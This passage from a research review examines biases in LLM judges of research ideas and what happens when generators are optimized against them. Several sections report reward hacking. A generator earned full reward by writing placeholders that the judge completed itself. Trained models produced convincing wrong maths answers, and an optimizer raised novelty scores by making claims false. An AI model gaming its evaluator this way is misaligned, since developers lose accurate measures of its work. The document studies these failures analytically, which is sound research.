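In each of these rankings, however, all 600 ideas had the same style. If inflated wording added one point to every idea, the order would stay the same and the measured change would be zero. The figures therefore leave out the main advantage a generator could gain from inflated wording, which is beating plainly worded competitors. They also include any changes caused by inconsistent judging, which would occur even if the judge scored the plain versions twice.

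A better test would inflate a random half of the ideas and leave the others plain. With no bias, about 15 of the top 30 would be inflated. A count of 22 or more would be unlikely to occur by chance.

### Whether the substance stayed the same

The benchmark depends on rewrites that don't change the substance. Two annotators compared samples of the rewrites with their sources, and the published results cover 40 pairs for each of six kinds of rewrite. They judged the scientific quality unchanged in 95.0 per cent of the paraphrases but only 82.5 per cent (33 of 40) of the "Ultimate Hype" versions. A judge could have had good reason to score the other seven differently from their sources. The inflated example above has the same problem, because its claim about finance and medicine is partly a claim about what the work could achieve.

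Ji and colleagues report 320 checked pairs, but their printed results by type add up to 240. Those results omit the versions with novelty claims and with a focus on applications, which would account for the difference at 40 pairs each. The check on novelty claims matters most here, because developers usually ask a judge to score novelty.

The choice of judges also limits the findings. Five of the six have between 4 and 27 billion parameters or are built on a model of that size, and none comes from the leading closed families. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 treat padding and the order of answers differently from those of 2024, so a result for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, may not apply to a current one. The benchmark shows that wording can outweigh substance in some judges that researchers can download, but a developer would have to test any other judge before relying on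 it. Ji and colleagues also trained a module, SciStyleExtractor, to warn judges about style.

All of the texts described an idea and a method, and nobody has run the same test on research questions alone. Style could affect the scores of questions less, because a short question has less room for grand language, or more, because it has less substance to judge.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared how often models and human reviewers credited a problem as original, though only in reviews of whole papers. Llama-3.3-70B listed the problem's originality as a strength 21 percentage points more often than human reviewers did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 9.5 points more often. Gemini models were within about one point of the humans. The comparison doesn't show whether the papers' own claims of novelty caused the difference, but a judge that takes such claims at face value would produce the same pattern.

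### Whether fashionable topics score higher

A fashionable topic may deserve a higher score, because an answer may help more people when thousands are working on the problem. The answer may also be worth less, because someone else would probably have found it soon. A judge is biased toward fashion only if it gives a topic more credit than the value of the answer justifies, and this bias is much harder to measure than a reaction to wording.

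*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026), the largest relevant study, used two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, to score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The scores followed the four-level quality scale of Britain's national research assessment. Thelwall averaged five scores for each article, then looked for words that were more common in the higher-scoring or lower-scoring half.

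When GPT-OSS-120B scored papers from their titles and abstracts, the word "virus" appeared in 8.7 per cent of the higher-scoring half and 3.2 per cent of the lower. "Questionnaire" appeared in 1.8 per cent of the higher half and 5.3 per cent of the lower. Mentions of genes and cells were also associated with high scores, and mentions of patients and students with low ones. Some of these patterns appeared within single journals, so differences in the journals' standards can't explain all of them.

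Articles about Covid-19 were among the lowest-scoring groups, even though the articles studied date from 2020 to 2023, when Covid-19 was a very fashionable medical topic. This doesn't fit a simple preference for popular topics. Many researchers may have written their Covid-19 articles in a hurry, so the low scores could be fair. Without expert ratings of the same articles, Thelwall could not tell a biased score from a correct one. Human assessors also score some topics, including education research, lower than others.

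Gemma 3 scored machine learning research higher and virus research lower than GPT-OSS-120B did. The two sets of scores can't both be right, so Thelwall could conclude that at least one of the models has a topic bias. If each served as a judge in training, they could push generators toward different subjects.

The score also depends on how much the judge reads. GPT-OSS-120B rated machine learning articles relatively higher when it saw only the title and abstract than when it saw the full text. A problem formulation is also short and has no full text that could correct a first impression.

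Thelwall found the word "novel" in 12.0 per cent of the higher-scoring half and 6.1 per cent of the lower. Claiming novelty may raise the score, or more original papers may use the word more often. The cause is also unclear in *LLM-REVal* (2025), which found that model reviewers undervalued papers on biases, risks and limitations. Papers on similar topics with a more positive framing tended to score higher, so the models may have marked down the negative tone rather than the subject.

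Topic may explain some of the agreement between models and experts. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) suggests models may recognise the topics and methods that experts in a field tend to value. A judge that did only this would agree with experts fairly often, but it would also give a good score to a weak question on a topic experts like.

### What generators choose to write about

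Generators favour certain topics. Chen and colleagues gave models the papers that published research had built on, then compared the concepts in the models' ideas with those in the human ones. This comparison covered two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each wrote about as many ideas as there were human ones, so if all three sources used a concept equally, about 67 per cent of its uses would come from the models.

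| Concept | Share of uses that came from the models |
|---|---|
| Multi-omics integration (combining several kinds of biological data) | 95.0% |
| Diffusion policy (a method for controlling robots) | 93.1% |
| Multimodal generation | 91.2% |
| In-context learning | 90.2% |

Concepts from work on LLM agents were also well above an even share. The human ideas more often covered narrower subjects, such as trajectory tracking or molecular binding. The two models' ideas for the same paper resembled each other (average similarity 0.83) more than they resembled the human idea (0.72 and 0.78).

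These differences are in the ideas that models generated, without any selection by a judge. The models may repeat such terms because the terms are common in their training data. A judge trained on similar data could have the same preference, and selection would then make these topics even more common. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Training a judge on citations could also make it favour popular topics, because papers on them can draw more citations. Jiang's HindSight score has a similar bias.

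### An experiment that would isolate fashion

No published study appears to have isolated a preference for fashionable topics in problem formulations. The easiest part to test is the effect of trend words, since some of them have plain equivalents. For example, "in-context learning" is the usual name for the way a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A judge could score both of these questions:

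- How does the number of worked examples in a prompt affect a language model's accuracy at long division?
- How does the number of in-context learning demonstrations affect a language model's accuracy at long division?

If two versions of a research question differ only in a fashionable term, the same experiment would answer both, so any consistent difference in their scores would be an effect of the term. If scores vary by about half a point from one reading to the next, 100 such pairs would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 points about 80 per cent of the time. More pairs would be needed if some terms have much larger effects than others.

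To test the topic itself, specialists would write pairs of questions with the same kind of gap, the same length and the same level of detail. One question in each pair would concern a topic where the number of papers is growing quickly, and the other a topic where it is steady. Other specialists would rate how valuable each answer would be, on the same scale as the judge. The premium for fashion would then be

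$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[(J_{\text{growing}}-J_{\text{steady}})-(V_{\text{growing}}-V_{\text{steady}})\big]$$

where *J* is the judge's score and *V* is the specialists' rating. A positive *F* would mean that the judge gives growing topics more credit than the specialists do. If the specialists are caught up in the same fashion, *F* will be too small.

Older models offer a partial check on whether fashionable topics raise scores, because a judge whose training data ends before a topic became popular can't have learned of its popularity. Researchers could give the same questions to an older and a newer model from one family, then compare how much scores rose for topics that became popular between the two training cutoffs and for topics whose popularity held steady. The steady topics are a necessary control because newer models also differ in ability. The test would work best for questions whose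 value did not change between the cutoffs, and specialists would have to help choose them.

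## What happens when a generator is optimized against the judge

When a developer uses a biased judge's scores to select questions or train a generator, the harm depends on how strongly the judge rewards the wrong feature and on whether better questions tend to have more or less of that feature.

### Where the gains from selection go

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real judge. Suppose each candidate formulation has a quality *Q* and a presentation *P*, and the judge gives it the score

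$$S = Q + bP + E$$

where *b* is the weight the judge gives to presentation and *E* is random error. All three follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error is unrelated to the other two, while quality and presentation have a correlation of *ρ*.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore 2.51 × sd(*S*) above average, and its expected quality is

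$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(Q,S)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}\times 2.51=\frac{1+b\rho}{\sqrt{2+b^2+2b\rho}}\times 2.51$$

| | *b* = 1, *ρ* = 0 | *b* = 1.5, *ρ* = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| cov(*Q*, *S*) | 1 | −0.2 |
| sd(*S*) | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Winner's score, compared with the average | +4.34 | +3.41 |
| Winner's quality | +1.45 | −0.37 |
| Winner's presentation | +1.45 | +1.29 |
| Winner's random error | +1.45 | +1.84 |

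When *b* is 1 and quality and presentation are unrelated, selection is worthwhile, but quality accounts for only a third of the winner's 4.34-point lead, and presentation and luck account for the rest. A perfect judge would have picked a candidate whose quality was 2.51 points above average instead of 1.45.

When *b* is 1.5 and the correlation is −0.8, the winner still scores far above average, but it is 0.37 worse than a candidate picked at random. Selection lowers quality whenever

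$$1+b\rho<0$$

With a correlation of −0.8, selection lowers average quality at any *b* above 1.25. If the correlation is zero or positive, selection never lowers average quality, although a judge that scores mostly on presentation may barely raise it. Adding candidates magnifies the effect in either direction. With 1,000 candidates, the multiplier is 3.24, so the winner's quality becomes +1.87 in the favourable case and −0.48 in the unfavourable one.

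*P* can stand for any feature that earns points without adding quality, such as narrowness in the RQ-Bench questions. Nobody appears to have measured *P*'s correlation with quality among generated formulations. Earlier filtering can make this correlation negative. If a first judge has already removed low-scoring candidates, the remaining candidates with weak content tend to have strong presentation.

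### How training differs

In the favourable case above, the winner selected from 100 candidates has presentation 1.45 standard deviations above average. Training can shift the average itself. If a generator learns to improve the presentation of everything it writes by three standard deviations, its average score rises by 3*b while quality stays the same.

Random scoring error matters less in training than in selection, because a generator can't learn a way of writing that reliably benefits from it. Training therefore raises scores by changing quality or presentation, and presentation is probably easier to change. A generator can add a claim of novelty to any question, but finding a better question may require knowledge it doesn't have.

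When the reward depends on beating the rest of the group, as in Tong and colleagues' training, a trick no longer gives any attempt an advantage once they all use it, so training stops reinforcing it. But training doesn't discourage the trick either, so it remains in everything the generator writes.

Researchers call the general problem reward overoptimization. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in models optimized against a learned stand-in for human preferences, using both best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning. Output quality, measured by a separate "gold" standard, rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. The model above cannot produce this reversal because it assumes the same relation between score and quality at every level. With a real judge, optimization may improve quality up to a point, even if going much further reduces it.

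### Exploits in "Debate as Reward"

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how a generator exploited a judge of research ideas. They used a language model to extract research questions from papers accepted at two machine learning conferences, leaving out any hint of the solution. One example is "How can the generation of novel scientific research ideas be automated and accelerated?" A generator with 14 billion parameters then proposed an idea for answering each question.

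The judge, a model with about 120 billion parameters, received the question, the proposed idea and the abstract of the published paper. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's core method and 0 otherwise. The reward thus measured agreement with one known solution, and nobody scored the question.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge, read the generator's output during training, and found four main exploits. For each exploit, the table adds a likely reason it could earn a reward and a possible counterpart in a problem formulation. Of these additions, they tested only the placeholder's effect on their own judge.

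| Exploit | How it could earn a match | Possible counterpart in a formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Very long ideas | More text has more chances to overlap with the abstract | Many sub-questions, one of which sounds important |
| Vague, generic ideas | A broad statement contradicts little in the abstract | A broad aim, such as making AI more trustworthy |
| Specific but irrelevant detail | Technical terms make the idea look like a worked-out method | Datasets and thresholds with no bearing on the question |
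| A placeholder where the idea should be | The judge supplied the idea itself | A missing central assumption that the judge fills in |

Plans also grew longer in Goel and colleagues' early training runs, so length is a familiar problem. The placeholder is a stranger one. The generator wrote "... your answer here ..." in place of an idea. The judge, which had the question and the published abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract and awarded a 1.

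Salimi and colleagues don't count how often each exploit occurred, but their reward curve shows how common the placeholder became. The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by the eleventh. Each reward was either 0 or 1, so nearly all the outputs must have been earning the full reward by then. Salimi and colleagues attribute the rise to the placeholder, not to better ideas.

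The training method helps explain why the change was so fast. The generator wrote eight attempts per question, and each was compared with the group average. If one placeholder earned 1 and seven real attempts earned 0, the placeholder would score 0.875 above the average and be strongly reinforced. Once all eight attempts earn 1, none scores above the average, so nothing pushes the generator back towards writing ideas. The researchers had also set the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model to zero.

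They describe the generator as producing the placeholders intentionally, but intent isn't needed to explain them. Its instructions included a template with a bracketed description where the idea should go. The generator may have copied something like it by accident, and the reward would then have reinforced the copying.

The reward curve alone looked like a success. The researchers discovered the problem by reading outputs that had earned a 1, and they fixed it by changing the judge, eventually to several models that debate each other. An earlier design, which imitated a conference reviewer assessing novelty, stopped some exploits but introduced new ones that manipulated the novelty judgement. These new exploits are the part of their experience closest to the scoring of formulations, but the researchers give no examples of them.

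After these repairs, training seems to have produced real improvement. Experts rated ideas for 30 open research questions from doctoral students without knowing which system had written each idea. The trained generator's ideas averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the same model before training. Feasibility was slightly lower, at 3.13 against 3.29. Training may not account for all of the gain, because the trained generator had the advantage of writing ten ideas per question and submitting the one it picked as most novel.

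A judge of formulations usually has no published answer to consult, so it could not fill in a placeholder in quite this way. It might still interpret a vague question charitably and score that better version instead of the question as written.

### More convincing wrong answers

In school mathematics, an investigator can measure judge gaming by checking every answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected, and ran the whole cycle twice.

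A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, and its results were not fed to the generator or the judge. On 1,319 test problems, averaged over three training runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent. The share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou had made the model answer in a short, fixed format with its extended reasoning turned off. This was a deliberate way of leaving room for errors. If *a* is the share of correct answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

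$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a$$

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. A generator that is nearly always right has few errors to disguise.

| Setting | Correct before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning allowed, harder variant of the test | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
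| 4 billion parameters, general factual questions | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The 0.74 gap therefore comes from an artificially difficult setting, and current models with reasoning would show a much smaller gap on school mathematics. The formula is more useful for estimating the possible gap on research questions. If only one in ten generated formulations were worth pursuing, the judge could still accept all ten, which would give a gap of 0.9. Nobody knows the true proportion, and "worth pursuing" is not a yes-or-no property like the correctness of a sum.

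A control experiment showed that the judge's rewards caused the inflation. When Zhou kept the data and training method but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap hardly changed.

After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter, on average, than those it had accepted before, so a limit on length would not have caught them. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

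Other judges made the same mistakes. Zhou tested the answers on other companies' models, which had not been used in the training. In one of the three runs, training raised the share of wrong answers that Google's Gemma accepted from 76 to 92 per cent, and the share that Meta's Llama accepted from 48 to 57 per cent. Studies that train against one model judge often test the result with others, as Tong and colleagues did, but Zhou's result shows that agreement from the other judges is not independent evidence of improvement.

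When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both generator and judge, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none. In the three affected runs, the outputs did grow longer. All five runs used the same method with different random starting conditions, so one run without inflation would not show that a training setup is safe.

Zhou also tested selection without training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, and automated tests checked which were correct. With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate was 0.20. Keeping the program the judge rated highest of the 16 widened the gap to 0.59, while the share of correct programs rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. The possible improvement from selection depends on how many problems had a correct program among the 16, but this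 judge achieved little of whatever improvement was possible.

An answer in mathematics or code can be plainly wrong and still look right, whereas a poor research question is usually unimportant or too narrow. A convincing case for an unimportant question may be harder to expose than a wrong answer, because no later calculation contradicts it.

### A selection rule that worked

Selection can also yield claims that are true more often than other models expect. Shanglin Yang and Zhan Shi tested this in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, using hypotheses whose truth they could look up. Their main source was NAS-Bench-201, a table of measured results for a whole family of small image-recognition networks. A hypothesis might be that a certain change to a network helps more when one of the network's connections is missing.

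Yang and Shi counted a claim as true if the difference was at least 2 percentage points in the stated direction on each of the three image datasets. Of 1,740 possible claims, 198 were true, so random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time. They pre-registered their main tests, writing down the criteria for success before running them.

In the baseline method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten claims in one step. In the other method, it drafted 30 claims and then kept ten in a separate step. Its instructions were to keep claims that it thought at least 55 per cent likely but expected other models to put below 50 per cent. Each method had 24 runs.

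The main measure was excess truth. If *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and *π* is the probability that a panel of other models gave it after statistical correction, a run scores

$$R=\sum_h (T_h-\pi_h)$$

A true claim that the panel thought 70 per cent likely earns 0.3, and a false one costs 0.7.

| Method | Excess truth per run | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims in one step | 1.10 | 79% |
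| Draft 30, keep ten by the rule | 2.87 | 83% |
| Draft 30, keep the ten likeliest to be true | 0.91 | 82% |
| Draft 30, keep ten at random | 1.32 | – |

The selection rule raised excess truth by 1.77 over the baseline, and by 1.95 over new baseline runs. The share of true claims rose much less, so the "truth" in the title mainly means true claims that the panel had not expected. Keeping the most likely claims did not help because the panel expected those too.

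This is encouraging, but less secure than the small *p*-values (below 0.001) suggest. Yang and Shi tested the rule with one generator on one benchmark, after choosing it from 19 evaluations of different setups. The 240 claims it kept included only 93 distinct claims. Allowing for that repetition widened the 90 per cent interval for the gain over the baseline from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. Of the 1.77-point gain, 0.73 points came from avoiding false claims, most of which had narrowly missed the 2-point threshold.

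The generator chose among its own claims, using a rule from an automatic optimizer that received scores based on the measured results. No novelty judge was involved. The experiment therefore shows that selection can work when something outside the judge has shaped the rule, but not that a judge's novelty scores would have led to the same choices.

### The same generators, optimized for a judge

Yang and Shi also ran the optimizer to maximize a judge's score. Claude Opus 5.5 gave each set of hypotheses one rating from 1 to 10 for novelty and another for quality. Over three rounds, the optimizer rewrote the generator's instructions and workflow to raise the total. Yang and Shi then applied the resulting instructions and workflow, unchanged, to other generators and to HPOBench, a table of 30,000 configurations for small neural networks.

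| Benchmark | Generator | True claims, baseline | True claims, judge-optimized | Judge's total, baseline | Judge's total, judge-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | not scored | not scored |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
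| HPOBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The judge's total score rose by 0.3 to 1.8 points out of 20, while the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 per cent. Yang and Shi had also pre-registered this comparison, but it covers only one optimized setup from one run of the optimizer. Another run might have found a less damaging way to raise the score.

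In an earlier set of 72 runs, the judge's quality ratings correlated at 0.53 with the number of true claims, but its novelty ratings correlated at −0.58 with how likely the panel thought the claims were. Unlikely claims are less often true, so this resembles the worked example with a negative correlation. The optimizer raised the total score mainly by raising novelty.

It did so partly by banning the two types of claim that were most often true, "because experts find them obvious". On HPOBench, its claims were also true less often than the baseline's claims of the same type (35 to 43 per cent against 80 to 96 per cent), so the change in type cannot explain the loss there.

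When Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation attached to each claim, the judge still preferred the optimized sets in four of six comparisons, so better presentation was not the main cause either. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the optimized sets higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six. The optimized claims may really have been more surprising, but it was easy to make claims surprising by making them wrong.

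The ratings of individual runs were also very noisy. When the same judge scored the same runs again, the correlation between its first and second total scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.62. Averages over 24 runs were stable enough to compare methods, but a developer who used this judge to pick the best single run would have been relying largely on luck.

The loss of truth only partly carries over to problem formulations. "Does this change help more when the connection is missing?" is a legitimate question even if the answer is no. But "Why does this change help more when the connection is missing?" assumes that it does, so the formulation is wrong if that assumption is false. A generator rewarded for surprising questions could learn to build surprising but false assumptions into them.

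Even a measure based on known truth can reward the wrong thing. Yang and Shi at first asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under a given condition, and treated the remaining probability as the chance that it was lower. But the panel expected no effect in most cases, so true "lower" claims almost never counted as surprising. When Opus was given the results of about 100 small experiments before proposing claims, it made more "higher" claims, and its score on NAS-Bench-201 rose from 1.08 to 2.12. The shift in direction accounted for almost the whole gain. The faulty measure passed three pre-registered rounds of confirmation before an outside audit led the researchers to correct it, which eliminated the gain.

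### Generators trained on judged novelty

No published study appears to train a generator of research questions on judged novelty and then independently measure the questions' substance. A few come close, but each lacks at least one part of this design.

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of research proposals. The generator received the title of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation and wrote a plan for several years of work. Because a title leaves the precise problem open, the generator had to formulate the problem as well as propose methods. Before writing, it could search the literature, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption. A model judge scored each proposal on novelty (its distance from earlier work), feasibility and relevance, and the reward was the average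 of the three scores.

Kargupta and colleagues compared the results with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from records of the funded projects. GPT-5.1 also judged originality. Training raised the smaller generator's win rate against these references from 2.5 to 56.3 per cent for originality, and from 0.5 to 29.9 per cent for expected citations, as scored by the larger of Tong and colleagues' citation judges. The trained generator beat the untrained model on originality in 97.6 per cent of direct comparisons.

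Two people judged a subset of the proposals and agreed with the model judges in 72 to 77 per cent of cases. This agreement gives the model judges some support, but it does not show how much better the trained proposals were. A win rate of nearly 98 per cent could reflect a large improvement or a close fit to what model judges rate as original.

One variation suggests that a generator can gain originality while losing substance. Kargupta and colleagues added a reward for the individual steps of the generator's reasoning, which raised its originality win rate by 5.3 percentage points and lowered its citation win rate by 3.7. Given the topic of using AI to transform online video lectures, this version proposed planting errors for students to find. The researchers considered the idea distinctive but criticized the proposal for unverifiable numerical claims and poorly supported measures of success.

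Replacing the judge with a formula changes what a generator can exploit. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, rewards ideas for being far from retrieved papers in an embedding space. A generator can't raise this score with persuasive phrasing, but an irrelevant idea could score well because it is also far from the literature.

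One part of *IdeaScientist* is closer to problem formulation because it trains a "gap finder" to identify what is missing from a set of papers. The reward combines a score given without a reference, a comparison with a reference and a check on citations. The score without a reference started high and left less room for improvement than the other two. Over the training episodes examined, the total reward had almost no correlation with length (−0.02), so longer output did not receive more reward. The gap finder could still have been rewarded for gaps that only sound important.

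The best human check on a trained question generator comes from peer review. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions a reviewer might ask a paper's authors. Experts first marked questions on whether answering takes real thought, whether the question cites evidence from the paper, and whether it concerns the paper's actual content. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these marks and used it to train the generator.

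Experts who didn't know the source of the questions gave the trained generator's questions an average of 0.66 out of 3, against 1.57 for questions by human reviewers. They did not rate questions from the generator's untrained starting model, so the result doesn't show how much training helped. But the scores allow a rough check for gaming. If the generator had learned to exploit the reward model, the reward model's scores should be higher relative to the experts' scores for its questions than for questions from systems that never trained on that reward.

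| Question writer | Experts' score | Reward model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| Trained generator | 0.66 | 0.55 | −0.11 |

The reward model gave all three slightly lower scores than the experts did, and the gap was no smaller for the generator trained against it. This is evidence that optimization against a learned judge need not lead to gaming, at least over a modest amount of training. The three criteria may have helped, because a reader can check each of them against the paper. Sharma and colleagues did not reward novelty or importance, and a question that exposes a weakness in one paper is not necessarily a good starting point for another paper.

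Training on measured results avoids judges. *Scientist World* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on 1,500 ideas that had already been implemented and scored. The researchers then implemented its new ideas in the same way at each stage of training. On held-out tasks, the median idea scored 41 on the study's own index before training, 84 after training on examples, and 106 after reinforcement learning. Each task came with its specification, so the generator learned to solve problems that someone else had formulated.

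## Whether experts are harder to mislead than models

Like models, experts make mistakes, and a weak proposal may mislead them. Yet critics of model judges usually treat the experts' verdict as the right one. In the 50 RQ-Bench comparisons, for example, the models' preference for generated questions looked like a mistake because two specialists mostly preferred the others. Researchers know a fair amount about how experts rate ordinary proposals, but much less about how well they would judge proposals from a generator trained on their own ratings.

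### The 2024 ratings

Most later work starts from a study in which Si and colleagues had experts rate proposals written by people and by a model. Of the 104 participants, 49 wrote a proposal, 79 reviewed, and 24 did both. Writers received $300 for one proposal on a topic such as coding or factual accuracy, and the top five earned another $1,000. For each human proposal, an AI system wrote one on the same topic, so a difference in topics can't explain a difference in scores. For a third set, one of the researchers picked the AI system's best proposals by hand instead of relying on the system's own tournament.

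The reviewers did not know who had written what. They produced 298 reviews, with two to four for each proposal.

| Average score out of 10 | Human | AI, ranked by the model | AI, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

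The AI proposals' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers analysed the scores by review, proposal or reviewer, but it was modest. Given the spread of the scores, a random review of an AI proposal would give a higher novelty mark than a random review of a human proposal about five times in eight. The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of the idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas.

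A language model standardized the proposals' style. It was instructed to change only wording and formatting, such as by replacing informal phrases with academic ones, and a researcher checked that each human proposal kept its content. AI proposals still averaged 1,186 words and human ones 902, and the scores don't reveal whether reviewers gave credit for the extra length or for the content it added. The edit would also keep a claim that nobody had tried the method before, because that is content rather than style.

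Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting the reviewers into two halves, using one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checking these against the other half's scores. The halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two machine learning conferences agreed 66.0 and 71.9 per cent of the time. The best model judge agreed with the reviewers' average verdict 53.3 per cent of the time. All five model judges' results are multiples of one sixtieth, so the test probably used about 60 ideas, and the difference between the experts and the best model would be fewer than two ideas. With so few ideas, neither the experts nor the best model did clearly better than chance.

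Even when experts disagree this much about single proposals, their average scores can show a real difference between groups, because each group's average includes more than 100 reviews. But averaging does not remove a bias that most reviewers share.

Later work has weakened both of the study's main results. The AI proposals were no longer rated more novel once researchers had carried them out, and some newer model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Another challenge came from experts who received different instructions.

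### Rating a proposal and searching for its source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-generated research documents, presume they were plagiarized, and look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by an early version of AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that corresponds point by point to one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit.

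Whenever an expert gave a score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors, who confirmed seven direct copies and five combinations, together 24 per cent of the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors to confirm another six claims, and including these raises the figure to 36 per cent. Only two documents seemed completely original.

One of the direct copies, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", had already been through the 2024 review. It proposed a way to estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are. Its reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, compared with 5.5 for the human proposal that Si and colleagues printed beside it. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper step by step under different names. For instance, the 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph".

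A novelty rating depends largely on whether the reviewer happens to remember something similar. If each of three reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of knowing the source, the chance that none of them does is

$$(1-0.2)^3 \approx 51\%$$

New terminology makes a reviewer even less likely to recognize an existing source, because it replaces the words that might remind them of it. Some of the 2024 reviewers did look things up, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper. But an expert who presumes that a source exists will search longer, and once someone finds it, others can check the claim.

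Models have the same difficulty. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether models could detect the copying. GPT-4o recognized 89.0 per cent of the copies when given the source and 68.5 per cent when it had to search for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 88.8 to 51.3 per cent.

The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by at least two points. More seriously, nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way, though reviewers in 2024 had criticized some of those as small variations on known methods. The study therefore shows that expert reviewers can miss a copied proposal, but not that AI proposals are more derivative than human ones.

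The experts were comparing methods, so the 24 per cent figure does not apply to problem formulations. Many papers can share a research question without copying one another. A search would still be useful for a formulation, but it would have to establish whether someone had already answered the question.

### What reviewers reward

The best controlled evidence on expert scoring comes from medicine, in a task fairly close to problem formulation. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, split a medical school's grant competition on endocrine disease into two phases. In the first, applicants submitted 150 proposals of about six pages, containing only research goals, hypotheses and approaches. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The reviewers rated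 the proposals' likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each reviewer was to a proposal's topic by comparing the standard subject headings for the reviewer's papers with those for the proposal. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the furthest. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the difference comes from their expertise rather than the proposals' quality. Boudreau and colleagues argue that specialists notice more flaws.

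The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject headings had never appeared together in the medical literature. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of this difference. Among the more conventional proposals, scores rose slightly with novelty. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they concede that highly novel proposals may really have been less promising.

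Si and colleagues' reviewers seem to have behaved differently, since their novelty scores correlated strongly with their overall scores (0.725). But they rated how new a proposal seemed to them, while Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that were actually rare. Experts may well like proposals that seem new and distrust those that are far from anything they know. A generator trained on their ratings would then learn to present familiar questions as new. Neither study tests this prediction directly.

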